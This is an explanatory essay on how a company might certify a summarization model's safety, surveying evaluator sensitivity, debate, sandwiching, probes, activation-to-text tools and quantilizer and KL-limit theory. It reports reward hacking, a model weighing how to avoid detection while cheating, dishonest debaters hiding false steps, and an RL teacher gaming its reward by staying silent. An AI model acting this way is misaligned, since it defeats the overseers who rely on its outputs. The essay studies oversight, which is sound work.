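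A set of tests is therefore an evaluator with its own sensitivity and specificity, and its sensitivity can be low. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that even improved tests written by language models caught at most about 30% of a set of deliberately difficult faults in model-written code. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), Python projects' general-purpose tests caught 5 of 29 real bugs. Tests written by a model caught 20, but the model had a much easier task because it had already seen each bug's description and fix.

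### Planted faults

The company could take 100 sound summaries of observational studies, change "is associated with" to "causes", and mix them in with the other summaries. It would know these 100 were bad because it had made the changes, and making such a fault is much easier than finding one. If the labelers approved all 100, the company would have exposed their blind spot without a better judge, though it would first have had to think of testing causal claims.

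Sensitivity can vary widely between kinds of fault. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent research papers and tested twelve AI reviewers. The errors were split about equally between citations, numbers, mathematics and more general matters. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, including 79.5% of the numerical errors but only 18.2% of the citation errors. The 61% therefore depends on the mix of errors, which the researchers acknowledge may not match the mix that occurs naturally.

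The best citation reviewer in astrophysics was the researchers' own system, which always retrieves and reads the cited papers. It caught 46.7% of citation errors. An agent with the same instructions could have retrieved the papers but never did, and it caught 26.7%.

A program can do better still if someone can express the fault as a rule. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) reports that a rule-based checker found all 553 faults planted in research claims, while two language-model judges with the same evidence found 342 and 319. The perfect score doesn't cover faults that nobody has written a rule for.

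Planted faults can also be easier to spot than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers on planted and real bugs in the same 42 hardware designs. The models missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, whereas a language model's own bug sits in code written to look right. The labels for the real bugs also needed checking, since six designs in the original collection had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. Those six accounted for half of the "bugs" that reviewers had missed.

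Planted faults are less useful for measuring false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that its planted errors are not a complete list of the defects in each text. If a reviewer finds a genuine defect that was already there, it counts as a false alarm.

### Waiting for consequences

Later research sometimes shows whether a paper's claim was right. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The results came out in April 2026, roughly eight to seventeen years after the papers, and interpreting them still required judgement. The study reports that thirteen ways of deciding whether a replication succeeded gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%.

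These results also measure something slightly different from the company's standard, which is whether readers understand what a paper found. A summary can be faithful to a paper whose finding later fails to replicate, and a summary that claims too much may turn out to be right by luck. The company also cannot wait ten years for such results before certifying next month's release.

Old outcomes can still help test evaluators. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, the same project had two independent teams collect expert assessments of claims. Comparing such assessments with replication results shows how often the experts were right, at least about claims from those years and fields.

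### From outputs that can be checked to outputs that cannot

Most of the company's summaries will have no outcome to check against. It could measure its evaluators on papers where records settle the truth, then assume that they do nearly as well elsewhere. Let Se_C be their sensitivity on checked papers and Se_U their sensitivity on unchecked ones. The assumption is

$$\mathrm{Se}_U\;\ge\;r\,\mathrm{Se}_C$$

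for some fraction r between 0 and 1. The share f of unchecked summaries that they flag includes the faults they catch and any false alarms, so f is at least Se_U p₀. It follows that

$$p_0\;\le\;\frac{f}{r\,\mathrm{Se}_C}$$

Here p₀ is the share of unchecked summaries that are bad. Suppose the labelers and the evaluator who reads methods sections together flag 40 of 1,000 unchecked summaries, all correctly, and catch 90% of the faults on checked papers. The company could also discard every summary they flag and treat what remains as its new reference. Writing s for r Se_C, the share of bad summaries left would be at most

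$$\frac{f\,(1-s)}{s\,(1-f)}$$

The table gives both bounds, leaving sampling error aside:

| r | Bad, at most | Worst case for best-of-16 | Bad after discarding flagged summaries, at most | Worst case for best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 52% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 5.6% | 60% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 77% | 5.1% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 98% | 19% | 97% |

Discarding the flagged summaries helps a lot if r is close to 1, but hardly at all if r is 0.2. To reach the rate of 1 in 1,600 needed for a 1% limit on best-of-16, the evaluators would have to catch 98.5% of the faults on unchecked papers. So r would have to be at least 0.985 even if they caught every fault on the checked papers.

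The company can't measure r without knowing the truth about the unchecked papers. It can only look at similar ratios from cases where both sides have labels. Mahmud's hardware reviewers were 0.96 times as sensitive to real bugs as to planted ones. The unaided judge in the perovskite study was about 0.6 times as sensitive to wrong answers from the database system as to those from the systems that retrieved text. When GPT-5.5 reviewed astrophysics papers, the ratio between its sensitivities to citation errors and numerical errors was 0.23. On machine-learning papers it was 0.63, so r can change with the subject even for the same evaluator and the same two kinds of error. The company can't infer its own r from these ratios, but all of them are below 0.985, which makes that value look optimistic.

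### Evidence on easy-to-hard generalization

If the evaluator is a model, the company could train it on checkable cases and hope that it learns a general skill. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two papers from 2024 that encouraged this hope. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that reward models trained on easy tasks could generalize to harder ones, even where models trained directly on the easy tasks did not. The second result is more relevant here because a reward model is an evaluator.

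Kordi and colleagues then tested generalization on a finer scale. They used the past results of thousands of models on six sets of questions to estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question, with the chance of a correct answer given by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

They sorted each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The gains shrank as the gap between levels widened, and some models ended up worse than before training. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and learned by imitating correct answers, so larger models or reinforcement learning might generalize better. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little correlation with what models found difficult. This is a bigger problem for a certificate, because the company might misjudge how far its unchecked papers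 are from its checked ones.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied the step from checkable to open-ended tasks. They trained a base model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. MATH500 is a set of math problems, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to open-ended requests over a baseline's:

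| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Math problems, with a program checking the answers | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Open-ended requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training only on checkable math raised the open-ended score from 4.3 to 29.9, which suggests that a good deal of skill carried over, but this was still less than half of what direct training achieved. More checkable data may not close the gap, since another model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts from a range of subjects scored only 30.3. Training on open-ended tasks, by contrast, produced almost all of the math gains.

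The open-ended scores also came from a language model. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the order stayed the same, but the scores for the two trained models fell to 8.9 and 21.9. The matching order supports the comparison, though both judges could still miss the same fault. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* also notes that the evidence for rewards that scale beyond human grading still comes mostly from mathematics and code, where outcomes are easy to check.

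Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the general version of this objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. They discuss the hope that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will produce good judgement on the rest. Models already write well, for instance, although most writing can't be checked automatically. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can supervise writing fairly reliably, so models' success at it is weak evidence about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. On those tasks, nobody can directly measure whether a skill has carried over.

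They think the way forward is either a theory of generalization good enough to predict the result or a better way to evaluate the hard task itself. To test either, they suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, or research problems whose solutions appeared after a model's training cutoff. The company could run a similar test by hiding the registry entries for some fields, training its evaluator on the rest, and checking its answers against the hidden entries. A good result would be evidence for a high r, but only to the extent that papers with registry entries resemble those without.

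## Strengthening the evaluator

Most papers have no registry entry to check a summary against, so the company may try to help its labelers judge better. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how people can reliably evaluate work they could not evaluate unaided. Most of its methods use AI models as assistants. Nobody has certified those models either, so researchers try to design methods that work even when the assistants are unreliable.

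### Critique, decomposition and debate

In *critique*, a model reads the paper and the summary and writes down a fault. It might write that the summary says coffee lowers blood pressure, but the second paragraph of the methods section describes a survey. The labeler reads that paragraph and decides whether the criticism is right. This takes a minute, whereas finding the fault would have meant reading the paper. The labeler doesn't have to trust the critic, because a false criticism usually fails the same check.

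In 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that labelers found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw model-written critiques. They also found signs that models can recognize flaws that they leave out of their critiques, so the absence of criticism is weak evidence that a summary is sound. Checking is also not always easier than producing. Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that language models often fail to refute subtly wrong programs for problems that they can solve themselves.

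*Decomposition* splits a hard question into easier ones. To judge a summary with ten claims, the company could assign each claim to a different labeler, who finds the passage behind it and decides whether the passage supports it. Nobody has to evaluate the whole paper. However, the summary is sound only if all ten claims are, so one wrong approval can let a bad summary through.

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers, a human labeler picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. If one model defends a misleading summary, the other gains by pointing out what the labeler has missed, and the defender gains by exposing false criticisms.

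Debate can also use decomposition. One model defends the summary, the other attacks a single claim in it, and they narrow the dispute to a small question, such as whether a certain paragraph describes random assignment. The labeler answers only that question. This could work well on the company's blind spot, because labelers who never open the methods section would now read the relevant paragraph.

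### What the theory of debate guarantees

In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a dishonest debater exploits the narrowing by splitting an easy question into many hard ones, with a false step that nobody can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still say that the number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but finding out which may require an impossibly long calculation.

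Their solution gives the two models different jobs. The *prover* answers the question and splits it into subclaims. The *estimator* only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim and labels the estimator's probability too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward proportional to the size of the error. The two models repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and at the last level a person answers what remains.

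Suppose a prover hides one false step among 100 subclaims and neither model can locate it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Any subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by one percentage point and the prover gets almost no reward. The estimator can still reject the whole argument, because its estimates allow for exactly one false step.

The main theorem covers questions that break down into d levels of subclaims, and an honest prover's success depends on two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer the question and all its subclaims correctly. The breakdown must also be *stable*, which means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies say a drug works. Overturning that majority takes errors in a quarter of the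 favorable studies, so ρ is 4. An honest prover then earns an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, some estimator can limit the average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the prover's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

The margin η can be as small as desired, but the estimator's computation grows with 1/η² and exponentially with the number of subclaims per level. This limit needs neither assumption, so a dishonest prover can't profit from unstable or unsolvable subclaims. (The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from the way an earlier version defined stability.)

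A second theorem bounds the error rate under these rewards. Suppose training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to its best strategy and the estimator replies as well as it can. If each assumption fails on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of the questions, the prover answers less than a fraction 5ε of them wrongly. For the company, an error rate of 1 in 1,600 requires ε to be 1/8,000. With ρ at 4 and three levels, each assumption may fail on only about one question in two million. A summary that needs all ten of its claims to be sound is less stable, because a single false claim overturns the conclusion. Its ρ is 10, which lowers the limit to one question in 80 million.

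Both theorems also assume that the person's answers to the smallest questions are correct, so the "right" answer to a large question is whatever follows from them. Debate can therefore correct labelers who overlook the methods section, but not labelers who read it and believe that a survey can establish a cause. Even a perfect debate ends with those labelers approving the causal claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work. They also stress that their result concerns averages, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate.

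### Scoring assisted non-experts against experts

To find out whether such help works on real people, researchers need to know the right answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called *sandwiching*, so named because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Non-experts answer questions with the model's help, and researchers compare the results with experts' answers, which the non-experts never see. In the company's case, the labelers would grade summaries with an assistant's help, and the scientist who reads papers in full would supply the expert answers.

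If the labelers match the scientist, the company can use them in the scientist's place. The test can't show that they are better than the scientist, because the answer key includes the scientist's mistakes.

In an early test by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could chat with an unreliable model answered hard questions better than the model or people alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how far such results extend. They chose questions on law, surgery and medicine, and the invented language Lojban, so that few participants would know anything the model didn't. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

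In the first study, 192 people answered four questions, chatted with a model, and then revised their answers. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Overall accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but anyone who accepted the model's original answers would have scored 75%. Participants who saw both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, and the arguments showed no overall advantage in the planned tests. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. Offering half of the participants a bonus made no significant difference.

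The model's wrong answers matter most for a certificate, since a labeler who approves everything is usually right but catches no faults. In the first study, participants reached the right answer in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to the right answer during the chat and argued for it. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

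The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. Its 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then did their own research for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73%, and the group without them scored 74%. In the first wave of participants, the group with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse. In a second wave, where each correct answer earned $15, the groups did not differ significantly. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would help.

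Online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The company's labelers would be prone to the same bias, because they see the finished summary first and know that most summaries are fine. Ten other people who worked without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study.

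The researchers also reanalyzed the data from Bowman and colleagues. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. The gap was larger in a replication (3.6 compared with 5.8). This suggests that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but only while people know things the model doesn't. The pattern doesn't prove this explanation, because harder questions could also have led to longer chats. On reading comprehension, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

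Other experiments have found clear benefits. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people judge debates about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The experiment resembles the company's situation because the debaters supplied evidence that the judges had not seen. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, to 70.1%, while advice from a single AI reduced it by 1.3%. Language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate judges, at 78.5%.

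*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed beforehand, so that existing knowledge wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the p-value for that gain was 1.0, so the data provide no evidence for it.

Results for AI judges are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps when weaker models grade the answers of stronger ones. It also describes experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025) on four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the model under oversight became stronger. The models that debate, judge and write summaries may also make the same mistakes.

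Debate can help people, particularly when they lack information that the debaters have. But even the 88% result leaves about one answer in eight wrong, far above the company's target of 1 in 1,600.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

The summarizer may internally represent a study as a survey even when it writes that coffee lowers blood pressure. If so, its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, might reveal the fault. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that models show a clear internal signal when they exploit flaws in their reward, and that probes detect it. But a probe cannot reveal information the model never represented, and training one normally requires labels.

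Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the difficulty with those labels in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal, but the AI's internal state might still contain the fact that the diamond is gone. To extract that fact, people train a "reporter" to answer questions using the internal state, and they label its answers according to what they can see. The reporter could learn to translate what the AI's internal state contains, or to work out what a person watching the camera would believe. The two kinds of reporter give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened, but differ when the camera footage is misleading.

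A probe for the summarizer could fail in the same way. Suppose the company trains it on 10,000 labeled summaries, of which 200 contain causal claims that the labelers wrongly approved. A probe that detects unsupported claims would disagree with those 200 labels, so training favors a probe that predicts the labelers' approval, which would disagree with none. Even if the company could identify and remove those 200 summaries, both probes would fit the remaining labels perfectly, and the labels would give no reason to prefer the one that detects unsupported claims.

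Some researchers have replaced labels with consistency. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, paired each question with a "yes" and a "no" answer. They trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ that minimize

$$(p_+ + p_- - 1)^2+\min(p_+,p_-)^2$$

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from outputting 50% every time. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was about 4% more accurate on average than the models' direct answers. The researchers could measure this because the datasets came with answers.

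Properties other than truth are also consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe scores perfectly on this formula. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question, the method often learned to detect the added word instead of the answer. "The labelers would approve this summary" is also a yes-or-no property, so a probe for it can be perfectly consistent.

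A later method, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), searches across many examples for labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. Models trained on these labels did about as well as those trained on correct labels, and better than those trained on crowdworkers' labels. This is good evidence that a model can sometimes supply better labels than its evaluators. But the researchers again needed tasks with known answers to show this, so applying the result to the company's unchecked papers requires assuming that it holds there too.

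### Turning activations into text

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained two models together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. A closer match between the original and rebuilt activations means the text must carry more information. Training from scratch produced nonsense, so they first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude.

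The descriptions have helped researchers find real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the requests into English but not the replies. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, reports that the descriptions also showed a model considering how to avoid detection while it cheated on a training task.

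The texts also contain many false details, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right. They used the method to detect when a model suspects it is being tested. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so they could not check the results against the truth. Instead, they made some situations more realistic and confirmed that the texts mentioned testing less often.

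An accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeated the training on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but started from deliberately false descriptions. The rebuilt activations explained 68% of the variation, compared with 70% after normal training, even though a model judge found 99.3% of the statements implausible. Normal training also did poorly, with only 7.6% of statements plausible by the end. Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 did much better. According to the post, 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were plausible. The company would need the details, such as whether a particular study was a survey.

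*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Translating activations into text is proving practical, and Anthropic uses monitors based on it in production, but its interpretability team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

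For now, the company could use these tools to decide which papers to read. If the text for a causal summary mentions a survey, someone can check the methods section.

### The faults that assistance leaves behind

Suppose that critiques, debates and readings of the activations raise the number of flagged summaries from 20 per 1,000 to 36, and that checking against the papers confirms every flag. If the reference had 40 bad summaries per 1,000, only 4 remain after the company discards the flagged ones, and best-of-16 returns a bad summary at most 6% of the time. If it had 120, 84 remain, and that upper limit is 77%.

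The 36 flags are compatible with either number. More debates might not show which is right, because the other 84 faults could look sound to the debaters as well as the labelers. The company would have to grade a random sample of the summaries that passed, using a method that does not share the blind spot. In a sample of 1,000, it would expect about 4 bad summaries in the first case and 87 in the second.

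## Trusting the people whose behaviour the reference imitates

The company could also try to certify the reference without grading any of its outputs. Base models and supervised fine-tuned models both imitate people, and scientists have summarized each other's papers for generations with mostly tolerable results. If the reference writes as they do, its summaries should be about as safe as theirs, whether or not the labelers can judge them.

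This argument applies well to quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction q of the reference's outputs. MIRI suggests a reference that weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it.

### The quantilizer guarantee

Let C be an output's true cost, which is never negative. A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[C]=\sum_y \pi_q(y)\,C(y)\;\le\;\sum_y\frac{\pi_0(y)}{q}\,C(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[C]}{q}$$

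where π_q is the quantilizer's policy. With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times the reference's, however the proxy reward goes wrong. The only fact needed about the reference is its average cost, which is supposed to come from human experience. Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind. If a policy makes some output more than 1/q times as likely, all the cost might happen to fall on that output.

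Carey restates the problem in terms of what the proxy leaves out. True value V is the proxy reward r plus a hidden part I, and the people who demonstrate the task must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_0[I]\;\ge\;-k$$

This means the proxy overrates their behavior by at most k on average. The reasoning is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it in the demonstrations. Carey says that if the hidden part can be anything, no strategy can guarantee good performance.

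The best strategy depends on what the proxy can miss:

| What the proxy can miss | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of any size, but no benefits | Quantilize | The quantilizer's average proxy reward, minus k/q |
| Benefits of any size, and harms up to c | Maximize the proxy, or imitate | The highest proxy reward minus c, or the reference's average proxy reward minus k |
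| Harms and benefits of any size | Imitate | The reference's average proxy reward, minus k |

In the first case, quantilizing has a better guarantee than imitation only if it raises the average proxy reward by more than k(1/q − 1). Suppose a misleading summary does one point of harm that the proxy reward doesn't measure, and the scientists mislead 2% of the time, so k is 0.02. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer has to raise the average proxy reward by more than 0.18 points. If the scientists mislead 10% of the time, the increase has to be more than 0.9 points.

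Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because a quantilizer may drop the rare, very useful outputs that offset harms in the reference's average. When the proxy can underrate an output by at most b points, Carey's version of the theorem lowers the guarantee by a further b(1/q − 1). For b = 0.1 and q = 0.1, this reduction is 0.9 points.

### What human experience covers

The company still needs a value for k. Suppose its scientists have published 30,000 summaries, and nobody has traced harm to one of them. If every harmful summary had been discovered, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are harmful. But if only one in a hundred is discovered, the 30,000 summaries provide only as much evidence as 300 checked ones, and the limit rises to 1%. Best-of-16 could return a harmful summary 15% of the time, even if the model imitated the scientists perfectly.

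Experience is therefore another evaluator, but it exposes some faults more readily than others. There may be an inquiry if a summary misstates a dose tenfold and a patient dies, but probably nobody will ever discover the mistake if a reader gives up coffee because of an unsupported causal claim. Experience still provides information that the labels lack, because consequences don't depend on what the labelers read.

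Trusting the people being imitated is most useful when the concern is disasters too large to overlook, which are also the main concern of the literature on quantilizers. MIRI's example is an AI that crashes the stock market while making money on it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even very advanced imitators of people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would not be imitating humans well.

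People may also have a clean record only because they were unable to misbehave. A model that works faster or knows more than the people it imitates could have opportunities they never had. Even in ordinary work, the model can face situations they didn't. A scientist usually summarizes papers from one field and can turn down a paper that makes no sense to them, whereas the company's model has to summarize every paper it receives.

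MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as if people made the decisions, so knowing how often people go wrong in a single decision is of little help.

### Which people the model imitates

A base model learns from everyone who wrote its training text, including advertisers, press officers and careful scientists. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting such a model with a statement that the writer is a good person. The model might still imitate someone who merely believes they are good. Asking for an exceptionally capable writer, or drawing many samples and keeping the best, favours unusual authors. The post warns that one of these could be a deceptive AI pretending to be a human biologist.

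Supervised fine-tuning narrows the group being imitated to people the company has chosen. This could get around the labelers' blind spot, because people can avoid a fault without being good at spotting it in others' work. Suppose the company's scientists always read the methods section before they write, and so make an unsupported causal claim in only one of every 10,000 summaries. If the model copies them exactly, best-of-16 returns such a claim at most 0.16% of the time, even though the labelers would approve every such claim.

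But the scientists may have the same habits as the labelers. If they write from the abstract and repeat its causal wording, 2% of their summaries might contain the fault, and the worst case for best-of-16 would be 28%. The labelers would approve the work of either kind of scientist, so the company can't use the grades to find out which kind it has hired. Carey's condition fails here because neither the proxy reward nor the demonstrations contain the lesson that a survey doesn't establish a cause.

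The company could find out how its scientists work, for instance by watching some of them write or by asking each one to cite the passage that describes the study's design. This would give it evidence about the summaries without having to grade them. In OpenAI's 2020 work on Reddit summaries, the reference imitated people who had summarized their own posts, and so at least knew what they had meant. Separate labelers supplied the comparisons. Using separate groups makes shared blind spots less likely, but two groups can still have the same habit.

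An expert could also grade the demonstrations, but the company has only a few thousand, probably too few to certify a rate of 1 in 1,600. Even if all of them were sound, the certificate would cover the scientists' behaviour rather than the model's.

### From the people to the model

Carey's experiments suggest that problems can arise in going from people to a model that imitates them. The quantilizer guarantee applied only to the pinball game, where the proxy could miss harms but not benefits. Yet plain imitation did better than the quantilizers in that game, as it did in one other task. Carey points out that the algorithms had only samples of human play, and that the trained quantilizers only approximated the policy in the theorem.

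*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identified a more basic problem. Suppose π_H is the people's policy, π₀ is the model that imitates them and π is the optimized policy. Imitation training makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H\|\pi_0)$ small, and the KL budget keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ small. A certificate based on the people's record needs $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_H)$ to be small, but this divergence can be infinite even when the other two are small.

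Their example uses only two possible outputs. Suppose the scientists never invent a result and the reference invents one in 1% of its summaries. The divergence of the scientists' policy from the reference is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. If the optimized policy is identical to the reference, its divergence from the reference is zero, but its divergence from the scientists' policy is infinite because it sometimes invents results and they never do. Optimization can also raise the rate of invented results from 1% to 10% while diverging from the reference by only about 0.14 nats.

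Good imitation does limit the reference's own error rate. If people never commit a fault and their divergence from the reference is ε, then

$$p_0\;\le\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}$$

For small ε, the right side is roughly ε. To guarantee a rate of 1 in 1,600, the company would need ε to be at most 0.0006 nats for a whole summary, or about four millionths of a nat per token for a 150-token summary. The company couldn't confirm this by measuring how well the model predicts human summaries, because part of the prediction error comes from variation in how people write, and nobody knows how large that part is.

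### Why more imitation data may not help

Cohen and colleagues studied whether the gap closes as the model sees more human behavior, using an idealized *Bayesian imitator*. This imitator considers every computer program that could predict people's behavior. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

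Take any program ν that describes people well, and let E be a simple event that has never happened. Now write a second program, ν′, that makes the same predictions until E happens and then pursues the proxy reward almost perfectly. No data collected before E can separate the two programs, so the ratio of their weights stays at

$$\frac{w(\nu')}{w(\nu)}\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}$$

where Δ is the number of extra bits in ν′. It depends on how many bits are needed to describe the proxy reward, the event and a target level of reward, plus a small constant. The problem resembles the one with the labelers, where two worlds produced the same record. Here, two accounts of the same people differ only in what they predict for a situation nobody has seen.

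The optimizer can wait for E and then follow ν′. If the imitator gives a total weight of one in a million to programs that switch in this way, following them uses ln 1,000,000, or about 14 nats. That covers everything the agent does afterwards, however long it runs. An agent that could pool a budget of 1.84 nats per task would have enough for the switch after eight tasks.

The amount of training data does not appear in the theorem's bound. More data makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but the complexity of the simplest one yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

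The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal proxy reward is dangerous and the optimizer is clever enough to achieve it. The imitator is also impossible to build, because no computer can consider every program. Cohen and colleagues reply that the imitator represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about real systems as they become more careful and open-minded.

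A different measure of distance doesn't necessarily help. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that if developers limit total variation distance instead of KL divergence, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the proxy reward, even when the reference imitates people perfectly. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out outputs that the reference would never produce.

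### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on the language model Mixtral-8x7B, then a strong open base model. The model served as the reference for a policy that played a teacher in a written conversation, and it also wrote the student's replies. A small classifier scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

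The researchers first tried the usual penalty per nat. A low penalty had no effect once the policy had found a rewarding strategy, and with a high penalty the policy never improved. They therefore built the limit into the policy itself, with a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They trained three policies with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

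With 20 nats, the teacher learned to write nothing. The student then often wrote nothing back, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty messages use few tokens, so the policy could collect many of these scores before the conversation ended. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the policy moved in the same direction but could not force silence as reliably.

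The policies used most of their divergence budget in the first few exchanges. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, the base model gave further empty turns a higher probability, so staying silent added very little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher was silent about as often as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more often at 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A developer who monitors only the divergence per token could miss this.

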